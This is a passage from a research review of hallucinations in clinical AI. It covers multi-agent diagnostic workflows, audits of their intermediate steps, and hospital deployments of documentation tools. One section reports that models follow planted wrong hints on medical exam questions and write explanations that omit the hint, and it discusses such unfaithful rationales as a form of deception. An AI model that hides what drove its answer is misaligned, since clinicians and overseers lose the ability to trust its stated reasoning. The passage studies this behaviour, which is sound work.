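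A team that mixes different models can also do worse than its best member. ReConcile, the mixed team in MedAgentBoard, scored 78.0% on MedQA, the lowest of the four teams. In a small trial by Xu and colleagues, an automatically designed workflow that combined GPT-4o mini with Claude 3.5 Haiku usually did no better than the best workflow that used only one of the two models. Different models make different mistakes, but including a weaker model also adds more mistakes.

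There is also evidence that dividing a task can help even when every agent runs on the same model. *Orchestrator Multi-Agent Clinical Decision Support System for Secondary Headache Diagnosis* (2025) describes a system of this kind that assigns the search for warning signs to several specialist agents. With a long, detailed prompt, every model tested had a higher F1 score when used as several agents than when used alone. With a simpler prompt, only the largest model benefited. Splitting up a long set of instructions may help because a single model struggles to follow them all at once. These are the developers' own results, and the multi-agent system again made more model calls.

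Bokov and colleagues also kept the model constant within each team. Each of eight models wrote opinions on difficult published cases from several specialist roles, then reviewed the opinions and combined them into one report. The combined reports scored higher than the main specialist's first opinion on all five criteria that applied to both, with some of the largest gains in factual grounding and coherence of reasoning. Factual grounding is a closer measure of hallucination than accuracy or harm, but an automated judge rated it on a scale rather than counting false statements. The combined reports also took much more computation to produce. Differences between models were larger than differences between structured and free-form reports.

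The evidence does not show that mixing models matters more than dividing the task. The evidence for mixing comes from better-controlled studies, but the gains are small, at 2.6 points in NOHARM and from one case to a few percentage points in the diagnostic tests. Dividing the task has helped with long instructions and open-ended reports, but those studies did not equalize computation. A direct comparison would require running four versions of one workflow on the same cases with the same token budget, with and without mixed models and with and without specialist roles.

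These results suggest a simpler experiment for MedAgent-Pro, which uses GPT-4o for most of its steps. Its developers could use a different model of similar strength for the step check and leave everything else unchanged. Counting false statements in the final reports would then show whether the second model catches fabrications that GPT-4o misses when it checks its own output.

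## What audits of the intermediate steps reveal

In an audit of intermediate steps, researchers look for errors in everything a system writes before its final answer. They usually save the output of every step, read a sample of the logs to define types of failure, have medical experts label some of the logs, and run an automated judge on the rest. The check of written reasoning in the 95-model study was a small audit of this kind. Larger audits have found unsupported statements in both workflows and single models, often even when the final answer was correct.

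### Auditing six teams of agents

*Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (Zhu, Gu and colleagues, October 2025, revised 2026) examines six multi-agent systems using a method called MedAgentAudit. The systems organize their discussions differently. In MedAgents, for example, specialist agents review a summary of their opinions until they agree or run out of rounds. ReConcile has no chair and takes a vote weighted by each agent's confidence.

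Two clinical experts defined ten types of failure by merging labels that GPT-5.2 generated from 720 logs. Two experts then independently labeled another 360 logs and found no failure outside the ten types. Their agreement was substantial, with an average kappa of 0.76.

The main audit used 600 multiple-choice questions, 100 from each of six datasets. Three of the datasets contain only text, and the other three include medical images. Each system answered every question with four different underlying models, for a total of 14,400 cases. At set points in each discussion, Gemini-3-Flash judged whether a particular failure had occurred. The agents never saw these judgments, so the audit did not change their answers.

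To test the judge, Zhu and colleagues picked, for each type of failure, 20 steps it had flagged and 20 it had not. Three experts reviewed each step and decided by majority.

| Failure | Share of cases | Flags confirmed by experts, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported or missed observation | 16.63% | 13 |
| Image or other required input ignored | 4.59% | 17 |
| Specialist roles that do not fit the question | 22.71% | 19 |
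| No specialist knowledge in a specialist's answer | 42.73% | 12 |
| Repetition of initial views | 98.42% | 17 |
| Conflict between agents left unresolved | 9.33% | 14 |
| Correct minority overruled | 5.11% | 14 |
| Authority bias (trusting an opinion because of the agent's role) | 28.76% | 13 |
| Contradictory arguments merged into one answer | 5.48% | 17 |
| Conclusion reversed between rounds without new evidence | 18.53% | 16 |

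A case counts as a failure if the judge flagged the problem anywhere in it, and each percentage covers only the cases the judge checked for that problem.

The 16.63% is the closest of these figures to a hallucination rate, but it also includes omissions, where an agent failed to mention a visible abnormality. The rate was highest for radiology images, reaching 36.14% on the VQA-RAD dataset.

Repetition has the highest rate, but that rate is probably the least informative, because one agent restating its view once is enough to count, and a reviewer who agrees with a correct answer may have nothing to add. Some reviews were useful. In a question about placing breathing tubes in a helicopter, a reviewer pointed out that 30 attempts might be too few to dismiss two tubes placed in the esophagus.

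Authority bias is a more serious problem. In one case, two specialists chose answer A for a pelvic CT scan, but the agent writing the summary followed the specialist labeled "Radiology" and chose B. A radiologist's opinion on a CT scan deserves extra weight in a hospital, but here the same model played every role, so the label was not evidence of better training.

Authority bias appeared in 35.30% of first summaries and 68.75% of third summaries, and Zhu and colleagues conclude that it strengthens as discussions continue. But several of the systems hold another round only when the agents disagree, so third summaries come mostly from disputed cases. The rise could reflect harder cases rather than a growing bias.

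The 5.11% rate for overruled minorities probably understates the problem, because most cases may have had no correct minority to overrule. The rate was 17–19% in the second and third rounds.

### How one misreading spread

One question from PathVQA, a set of pathology images, shows how a false observation can change a team's answer. The first agent chose the correct option, A, but mistook the specimen's label for a "surgical clamp" and called the picture a "surgical exposure". The other agents built on this description, and the team unanimously chose B, which was wrong.

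Checking the first agent's description against the image could have caught the error before anyone relied on it, while checking its answer would have found nothing wrong. In Singh and Pawar's experiment with financial reports, most of the benefit also came from checking the raw facts first. The final vote did not protect against the error, because the agents did not reach their conclusions independently.

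A team can also start without the expertise it needs. For a microscope slide of cervical tissue, MedAgents recruited specialists in radiology, internal medicine and surgery, but no pathologist. On PathVQA, the judge found roles that did not fit the question in 78.69% of the cases it checked.

### Accuracy against the same model alone

Zhu and colleagues also had each underlying model answer the same questions alone. The system was more accurate than the single model in 57 of the 144 comparisons, equally accurate in 17 and less accurate in 70. Averaged over all datasets and models, five of the six systems scored within about 0.6 points of the single model, and HealthcareAgent scored 3.5 points lower.

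Individual results varied much more. On VQA-RAD, ReConcile raised Gemini-3-Flash's accuracy from 69% to 79%, while HealthcareAgent lowered GLM-4.6V's from 82% to 68%. Most comparisons rest on 100 questions, so a difference of a few points could be due to chance.

The judge audited only the teams, so it is unclear whether discussion added hallucinations or removed them. A single model might also have misread the specimen label in the PathVQA image, and running the same check on its explanation would allow a comparison. The audit did not include systems that retrieve documents or use measurement tools, so its rates may not apply to MedAgent-Pro or DeepLens.

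### How reliable the judge is

The judge was better at detecting simple failures than hallucinations, with an F1 score of 0.974 for unsuitable roles and 0.743 for unsupported observations. It needs only the question and the list of roles to decide whether a pathologist should be on the team, but it has to read the image correctly itself to decide whether a shadow is really there.

Experts rejected seven of the 20 unsupported observations the judge had flagged and found two it had missed among the 20 steps it had passed. The misses matter because the judge passed far more cases than it flagged. In 1,000 cases, it would flag about 166 and pass 834. If 65% of the flags were right and 10% of the passed cases contained a missed error, the judge would detect about 108 errors and miss about 83. About 19% of cases would then contain an error, and the judge would have found little more than half of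 them. This is a rough estimate, because the experts reviewed single steps instead of whole cases and the 10% is based on only two missed errors.

Zhu and colleagues report that the judge, Gemini-3-Flash, found 96.5% of failures on average, but they calculated this from equal numbers of flagged and unflagged steps. It also judged teams that ran on the same model, and models are more likely to accept their own errors.

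A judge may also recognize that reasoning contains an error without being able to locate it. *C2-Faith* (2026) planted an illogical step in written reasoning. A DeepSeek model was the best at recognizing the step when asked about it directly, but OpenAI's o4-mini was better at locating it in the full text. The direct test included only illogical steps, so a judge that rejected every step would have scored perfectly. A workflow that redoes only the faulty step needs a judge that can locate errors and leave correct steps alone.

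### Errors of seeing, recalling and reasoning

The ClinHallu benchmark from Yang and colleagues audits a single model's answers about medical images, rather than a discussion among models. An automated judge compares each written stage of an answer (seeing, recalling and reasoning) with a reference. The table shows average results for five of the 11 models across four datasets with 7,031 questions in total.

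| Model | Correct answers | Hallucination in seeing | Hallucination in recalling | Hallucination in reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 80.1% | 25.8% | 4.0% | 2.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 69.1% | 41.9% | 18.7% | 4.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 63.8% | 50.8% | 18.8% | 4.4% |
| MedGemma-4B | 53.2% | 51.1% | 33.4% | 30.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 42.7% | 65.9% | 45.5% | 18.1% |

Visual errors were the most common type for every model, and many accompanied correct answers. Qwen3-VL-32B answered 63.8% of questions correctly and hallucinated about the image in 50.8% of its responses. These figures total 114.6%, so at least 14.6% of its responses must have combined a correct answer with a false description of the image. On VQA-RAD, the same calculation gives at least 26%.

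The low rates for reasoning seem to contradict Kim and colleagues, whose physicians blamed most of the remaining hallucinations on causal or temporal reasoning. But that finding came from written case reports, while Yang and colleagues used images. Before judging a model's reasoning, they also gave it the reference description and the reference knowledge. The 2.3% for Gemini therefore shows how often it reasoned badly from facts supplied to it. (MedGemma's high rate comes partly from responses that it failed to complete.)

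The most useful stage to correct depended on the questions. On VQA-RAD, replacing the model's image description with the reference raised accuracy by an average of 15.5 points, while doing the same with its medical knowledge raised it by 4.6. On MedXpertQA, which has harder specialist questions, correcting the description added 13.8 points and correcting the knowledge added 33.4. A measurement tool would suit questions like those in VQA-RAD, and retrieval would suit questions like those in MedXpertQA.

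Correcting a step sometimes made a right answer wrong. On MedXpertQA, supplying the reference image description corrected 42% of wrong answers but changed 22% of right answers to wrong ones. Some of these changes are probably random, because the models generated new text each time, using a setting that encourages variety.

The references are a weak point of the benchmark. One Qwen model wrote them, and another checked their format and whether they supported the right answer. A reference could pass this check and still misdescribe the image, and a supplied passage could hint at the answer. The second model also judged the tested models, most of which are Qwen models too. On a 10% sample, it agreed with human evaluators on 91.7% of the labels for seeing, nearly as often as the evaluators agreed with each other (93.2%).

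Yang and colleagues also trained Qwen3.5-9B on examples from VQA-RAD. Training on answers alone reduced the visual hallucination rate from 32.3% to 28.2%, while training on the full written steps reduced it to 22.6%. The two versions differed in accuracy by only 0.9 points, so a test of final answers would have missed most of the difference in hallucinations. Part of the improvement may come from the model learning to write like the references.

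### Correct answers from invalid workflows

*ClinLens* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents reach correct answers by valid steps. Its 126 tasks involve clinical data analysis rather than diagnosis. In one task, an agent compares models that predict a patient's deterioration using data from the first 24 hours of a hospital stay, and must link each note, scan and heart tracing to the right admission. Ordinary software compares the agent's intermediate files with a reference solution, so the results do not depend on a language model's judgment.

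The main analysis covers 1,260 runs with ten combinations of model and agent software. The agents gave 194 correct answers, but only 83 came from workflows that passed every check. In 55 of the other 111, the first failure was linking data to the wrong hospital stay or examination. In another 51, the agent's predictive model was not good enough, and in the remaining five, the agent broke the rules for making predictions.

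These numbers depend heavily on a few kinds of task. All 55 linking failures came from one of the 20 task types, where agents gave the right answer in 55 of 60 runs without a single valid workflow. Sixteen types produced no correct answers. The strongest system, GPT-5.6-Sol with the coding tool Codex, got 68 answers right, but only 37 of them by a valid workflow.

An agent that includes the wrong admission may still answer correctly if the answer hardly depends on that admission. The checks cannot distinguish this from luck, and the same error could give a wrong answer for another patient. Of the 194 correct answers, 111 (57%) had invalid workflows, but this is not an estimate for diagnostic systems, whose steps and checks are different.

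### Do written steps show how the model reached its answer?

An audit can find false statements in a model's reasoning, but even a true explanation may have little to do with the answer, as the deletion experiment by Bolla and colleagues suggested. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) calls faithfulness the clearest gap in current evaluations and argues that it should be scored separately from correctness and completeness.

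In *The Lancet Digital Health*, Reddy and colleagues treat plausible but false rationales as a form of deception, although models have no humanlike intent. They are concerned that such rationales make unsupported answers look well founded. There are no figures yet for how common this is in health care.

Tests with planted hints give some of the clearest evidence that models' explanations can leave out what prompted their answers. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial models on 100 medical exam questions, adding a line that named one option as the correct answer. When the hint was wrong, ChatGPT-5 followed it 74% of the time, Claude 4.1 Opus 80% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 85%. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint in about half of these cases, while the other two models' almost never did. When an explanation left out the hint, a reader would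 see only a medical argument for the wrong option.

In another experiment, Afolabi and colleagues took each step of a model's explanation, blanked out the matching content in the question and asked again. The answer changed for only about 10% of the steps. They conclude that removing steps helped more often than it hurt, but accuracy fell slightly for all three models. They had compared the share of wrong answers that became right with the share of right answers that became wrong. ChatGPT-5 started with only eight wrong answers, so each correction raised the first share much more than each new error raised the second.

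Newer models give similar results. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports that removing any single step changed Claude Opus 4.6-R's answer to medical questions less than 2% of the time. Such results are weaker evidence than those from the hints, because a good argument often still holds without one of its supporting facts.

In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) avoided some of this problem by also checking whether the written steps mentioned a change in the question. They reversed words such as "mild" and "severe", negated symptoms, or altered the patient's age or sex. In one example, they changed acute mountain sickness to chronic mountain sickness in the question, but Llama-3.1-8B still wrote about the acute form and gave the same answer. Across 11 open models, 72.9% of such edits neither appeared in the written steps nor changed the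 answer.

Two clinicians reviewed a sample of the edits and found that the original answer was still defensible after 98.5% of them, so keeping it was usually reasonable. A model could also have taken the new detail into account without mentioning it. But Xu and colleagues then damaged the written steps directly, for instance by deleting one or replacing a key word, and accuracy hardly changed. The models did not need their written steps, at least for these exam questions, because the question was still in the prompt and they could solve it again.

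Written steps can matter more in other tasks. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) found that about three quarters of the steps affected the answer when small Qwen3 models looked up artificial facts. An exam question may describe a familiar disease that a model can identify directly, while a lookup may require an intermediate result. Reading a long patient record could resemble either task, but the medical experiments used mostly short multiple-choice questions.

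### Checking the steps against the record

Steps that did not produce the answer can still help a doctor. *Critique of impure reason*, a review, argues that stated reasoning lets clinicians clarify why a model's recommendation differs from their own. Xu and colleagues accept that stated reasoning can help a reader audit an answer. For example, the doctor of the woman with pneumonia could catch the invented white cell count by checking her record, whether or not the count influenced the diagnosis.

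Checking the intermediate steps works best for hallucinations. Omissions are harder to spot, and checking won't reveal a hint that the explanation leaves out. Correcting a false statement may not change the diagnosis if the model never used that statement, so a doctor who finds an invented fact has reason to reconsider the whole answer.

In some structured workflows, the answer follows more reliably from the intermediate steps. In MedAgent-Pro, code calculates the risk score from the recorded indicators, so correcting a wrong cup-to-disc ratio changes the score, although the model still chooses the weights.

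## What clinicians and hospitals have observed

No published prospective study appears to compare a stepwise diagnostic workflow with single-model inference in patient care. Hospitals have mostly studied tools that write or summarize documents. These studies give some idea of how often models invent facts when working from real records and whether clinicians notice, but little evidence about diagnosis.

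### A tool that summarizes patient records

Bodanki and colleagues evaluated Epic IP Insights, a documentation tool built into the electronic patient records of a seven-hospital health system. According to Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026), the tool wrote 706 summaries for 445 hospital encounters. Users receive a finished summary with no intermediate steps to inspect, so as far as they can see, the tool works like a single model.

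The researchers built a detector from AI agents to count errors. It splits a summary into small factual statements, called atomic content units, and checks each one. They developed it on 30 summaries and compared it with physicians' judgments on another five. In the remaining 671 summaries, it flagged 11.79% of 40,452 units as hallucinations, or about seven of the roughly 60 units in an average summary.

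The detector agreed with the physicians on all but nine of the 295 units in the five test summaries (96.95%), but a detector that never flagged anything would have agreed on 88% if 12% of the units were hallucinations. If the detector was wrong equally often in the other summaries, the true hallucination rate could be anywhere from 9% (if every disagreement was a false alarm) to 15% (if every one was a miss).

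The tool used an average of only 5.8% of the notes available for a patient, or about 12 out of 200. Yesil Science calls this cherry-picking, but a small selection can still contain most of what matters because hospital notes repeat each other a lot. The danger is missing a fact that appears only in an unread note, such as a penicillin allergy. The hallucination rate does not include such omissions.

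A limit on input may be one reason such tools read so little. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* describes an older Epic tool at UC San Diego Health, which sent selected notes to GPT-4 with one fixed prompt. The notes and the summary together could not exceed 8,192 tokens, or roughly 6,000 English words. Current models accept much longer inputs, so developers no longer need such a low limit.

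The summaries also changed between attempts. When the tool wrote a summary twice, the two versions had the same meaning in only 37.9% of 385 pairs. Kalai and colleagues' simple check, which gives no answer when two attempts disagree, would have withheld about 62% of these summaries. Some differences may be harmless, since two correct summaries can select different facts.

In a survey, 97.8% of clinicians found the tool easy to use, and 45.9% felt comfortable relying on its output with little verification. Yesil Science interprets the second figure as a sign of skepticism. It could also mean that nearly half of the respondents trusted the tool too much, since the average summary had about seven flagged statements.

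### Drafts that staff have to correct

Nakano and Imura (2026), in *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation*, studied a documentation tool at a 290-bed hospital in Kyoto, Japan. In response to one prompt, a commercial AI service fills in nine fields, including past illnesses, physical function and clinical course. A spreadsheet macro copies the text into the hospital's template, and a therapist then checks and corrects it. This is close to single-model inference with human review, although the title uses the word "workflow". Nakano and Imura had no access to the service's internal design, so it may include steps they could not see.

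Reviewers compared 11 randomly chosen drafts with the patients' records and found 19 hallucinations and one omission. Nine of the 11 drafts contained at least one error. With so few drafts, the 95% confidence interval for that share runs from about 48% to 98%.

Six of the hallucinations were fabrications, and the other twelve were mostly outdated values presented as current. For example, a model might report the distance a patient could walk on admission as the distance at discharge. The number is in the record, so a check that only looks for a matching number would accept it. A fact table that stores a date with every value, similar to DeepLens's timeline, could help prevent such errors.

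The error classes came from *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (2025), which counts an error as major if it could affect diagnosis or management. Five of the six fabrications were major, compared with five of the other 13 hallucinations. Nakano and Imura, who developed the prompt and the macro, also rated the errors, so an independent team might have classified some differently.

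The median time to complete a summary, including corrections, fell from 23 to 10 minutes, although the therapists timed themselves and the comparison covers only 38 summaries. The error count applies to the drafts, so it does not show how many errors remained after the therapists corrected them.

A pilot at NYU Langone Health in New York suggests that reviewers may miss some errors. Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record-Based Large Language Model*, tested another documentation tool built into Epic's software. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* reports that the pilot covered 100 general medicine admissions. Residents (doctors in specialist training) edited a smaller share of the AI-generated summaries than of the physician-written ones, but senior physicians flagged more inaccuracies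 in the AI-generated summaries.

One explanation is automation bias, the tendency to trust polished computer output and overlook its mistakes. But the amount of editing is an imperfect measure of care. A resident may rewrite a colleague's accurate but clumsy sentence, or check a well-written AI sentence and leave it unchanged. The higher number of inaccuracies is stronger evidence that fluent drafts need closer checking than they get.

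*Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* describes a tool, developed in Taiwan, that summarizes patients' records for the next nursing shift. During development, the model sometimes produced an average body temperature that nobody had recorded. The developers instructed it not to add new values and required nurses to confirm every note, but they still considered the remaining risk unacceptable. They stopped using the model for vital signs, and the software now displays the recorded values directly. This prevents the model from inventing a temperature, whereas a warning or a later check only makes the error less likely to reach the next nurse.

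### A documentation workflow with a hallucination check

Stanford Medicine has also used a structured workflow for documentation in a hospital. Its system, MedAgentBrief, runs on Gemini 2.5 Pro and summarizes a patient's hospital stay. According to epocrates, a medical information service, the system drafts the summary, refines it and then checks it for hallucinations. It links each statement to its source note so that a physician can check the evidence. Physicians on a general medicine unit received the drafts by email and could use, edit or ignore them.

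Okoone's *Agentic AI tools for hospital course summaries*, a company blog post, reports that the system wrote 1,274 daily summaries for 384 discharges during the ten-week pilot. Physicians used its output in 57% of cases and judged that 88% of the unedited summaries posed no risk to patients. They flagged one case for possible moderate harm, but a later review cleared it.

Stanford University (2026) describes the summaries as safe, with rare errors, and reports a significant reduction in burnout among the physicians. The time savings were small and not statistically significant, with five of seven physicians cutting their median documentation time by up to 2.9 minutes.

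These results are encouraging for a system that worked from real records, but they don't show that the three steps reduced hallucinations. The published accounts include no summaries by Gemini 2.5 Pro alone for the same patients, and a single draft from that model might have been nearly as safe. The harm ratings came from the same physicians who received the drafts. If automation bias affected them, as it may have affected the residents in New York, they would have missed some errors and rated those summaries as harmless.

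### Advice about patients

*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* is closer to diagnosis. It assesses a system that gives advice in African primary care based on a clinician's notes. The study evaluates the system as a whole and does not compare a single model with a structured workflow.

Evaluators found hallucinated content in 50 of 1,469 responses (3.4%). The definition of hallucination included clinically inaccurate statements as well as fabricated ones. Bodanki and colleagues reported a share of statements rather than responses.

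In 14 of the 50 responses, the system misidentified a drug or misread an abbreviation. For example, it expanded "FGC" to "female genital circumcision" when the clinician meant "fair general condition". In another eight, it misinterpreted a measurement. One response flagged a blood oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, but the evaluators considered that level normal for a patient in Nairobi, at an altitude of about 1,800 meters. Retrieval from general medical literature might not prevent either mistake, because the system needs a list of local abbreviations and the clinic's altitude.

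In eight more responses, the system contradicted the clinician's notes. One stated that there were no signs of dehydration when the notes did not mention hydration at all. A busy clinician could easily take that as the result of an examination. (Evaluators did not explain the other 20 cases well enough to classify them.)

The NOHARM project, whose benchmark measures potential harm in specialist advice, also included a randomized study of physicians. Wu and colleagues recruited 101 board-certified generalists in the United States, and each wrote management plans for six written cases. For two cases they could use only conventional resources, for two they could also use GPT-5.4, working as a single model, through a chat interface, and for two they could use anything they liked, including other AI products.

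Wu and colleagues scored the 606 plans by whether they included appropriate actions and avoided harmful ones, with more weight on severe errors. Physicians scored significantly higher in both conditions that allowed AI than with conventional resources alone. Wu and colleagues call the gains modest, and the assisted physicians still scored below leading models working alone. Like the benchmark score, this score does not measure how often hallucinations occur.

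Many physicians made little use of AI. Some did not use it at all, and in cases where physicians did use it, they averaged only 1.8 exchanges. Physicians could use AI for 404 of the 606 plans, but the analysis of disagreements with GPT-5.4 covers only 222 of these, by 72 physicians. The other 182 were not necessarily written without AI, because physicians could have used other products.

Wu and colleagues found a larger difference in scores when they compared physicians who had used AI with those who had not. That comparison is weaker evidence because physicians chose whether to use AI, and those who did may already have been more thorough.

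Physicians often left out appropriate actions that GPT-5.4 had suggested, but also included some it had missed. Wu and colleagues calculate that plans with the valuable AI suggestions added would have beaten both the physicians and the model as they had used it. However, the researchers identified the valuable suggestions using expert ratings of every action, and a physician would have to recognize them without those ratings.

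### Why clinicians' recollections cannot give a rate

Kim and colleagues surveyed clinicians and researchers between September and December 2024 and received 70 complete responses. They report that 91.8% had encountered medical hallucinations and that 84.7% considered them capable of harming patients. The respondents used various AI tools for various tasks, including literature reviews and clinical decisions, so the survey does not separate diagnosis from documentation or single models from workflows. (Neither percentage corresponds to a whole number of people out of 70, so the number who answered each question must have been different.)

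The 91.8% is a share of people and does not show how often models hallucinate. If a model hallucinates in a share h of its answers and a clinician reads n answers, the chance of encountering at least one hallucination is

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − h)ⁿ

This assumes that the answers are independent and that the clinician notices every hallucination. About 92% of clinicians would have encountered one after reading 250 answers at a hallucination rate of 1%, or 24 answers at a rate of 10%. The survey result is compatible with both rates and many others.

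People who have had a bad experience with AI may also be more likely to answer a survey about hallucinations, which would raise the percentage. But clinicians can report only the hallucinations they recognized and remember, so their answers would leave out invented findings that looked plausible, which may be the most dangerous kind.

Voluntary error reports have a similar weakness. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes an assistant that a European university hospital uses mainly to find information and draft notes. The assistant combines one model with retrieval. A one-month pilot involved 28 physicians. After the hospital made the assistant available to everyone, 1,028 users held 14,910 conversations in five months, but the volume of feedback was lower than in the pilot. A hospital that counted only complaints could have mistaken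 this drop for an improvement in reliability. Yuksel recommends automated monitoring in addition to user feedback.

### How thin the published evidence is

The studies from hospitals and the NOHARM experiment had different comparison groups, and none of them compared a workflow with its underlying model.

| Study | System | Task | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yesil Science, on Bodanki and colleagues | Built-in tool | Documentation | Second summaries by the same tool |
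| Nakano and Imura | One prompt and human review | Documentation | Time taken before the tool |
| Small and colleagues | Built-in tool | Documentation | Physician-written summaries |
| Stanford University | Three-step workflow | Documentation | Physicians' earlier workload |
| Wu and colleagues | Single model | Advice on written cases | Physicians without AI |

For their November 2026 review, *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, Heydari and Alavi searched four databases for work published up to July 2026 and found 2,051 records. Only 21 sources met their criteria, and 16 of these were reviews, conceptual papers or opinion pieces. The other five were empirical, but none tested a stepwise diagnostic workflow in patient care.

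One of the five is the paper by Kim and colleagues. Another tested eight AI systems on clinical pharmacy problems and found that 75% of them overlooked contraindications, which are reasons not to give a drug. Two tested retrieval, one for questions about urology and the other for medical images. In the urology test, the system with retrieval gave better responses than the baseline model in 88.5% of cases and refused to answer a question about an invented disease. The fifth evaluated a multi-agent system, but that system was meant to help students manage their own learning.

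The count of five understates how much research exists. It omits Omar and colleagues' experiment with 300 fictional patients (published in 2025) and the study from Kyoto (May 2026). The search also required terms such as "hallucination" or "factuality", so it could have missed a clinical trial that measured only diagnostic accuracy. The review therefore can't rule out that a trial of a diagnostic workflow exists, but it shows that researchers who write about medical hallucinations have rarely tested a remedy on patients.

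A hospital could make the missing comparison without letting either system influence treatment. Both systems would run in the background on the same new patients, using the same underlying model. Clinicians would check each statement in the answers against the patient's record without knowing which system had written it.
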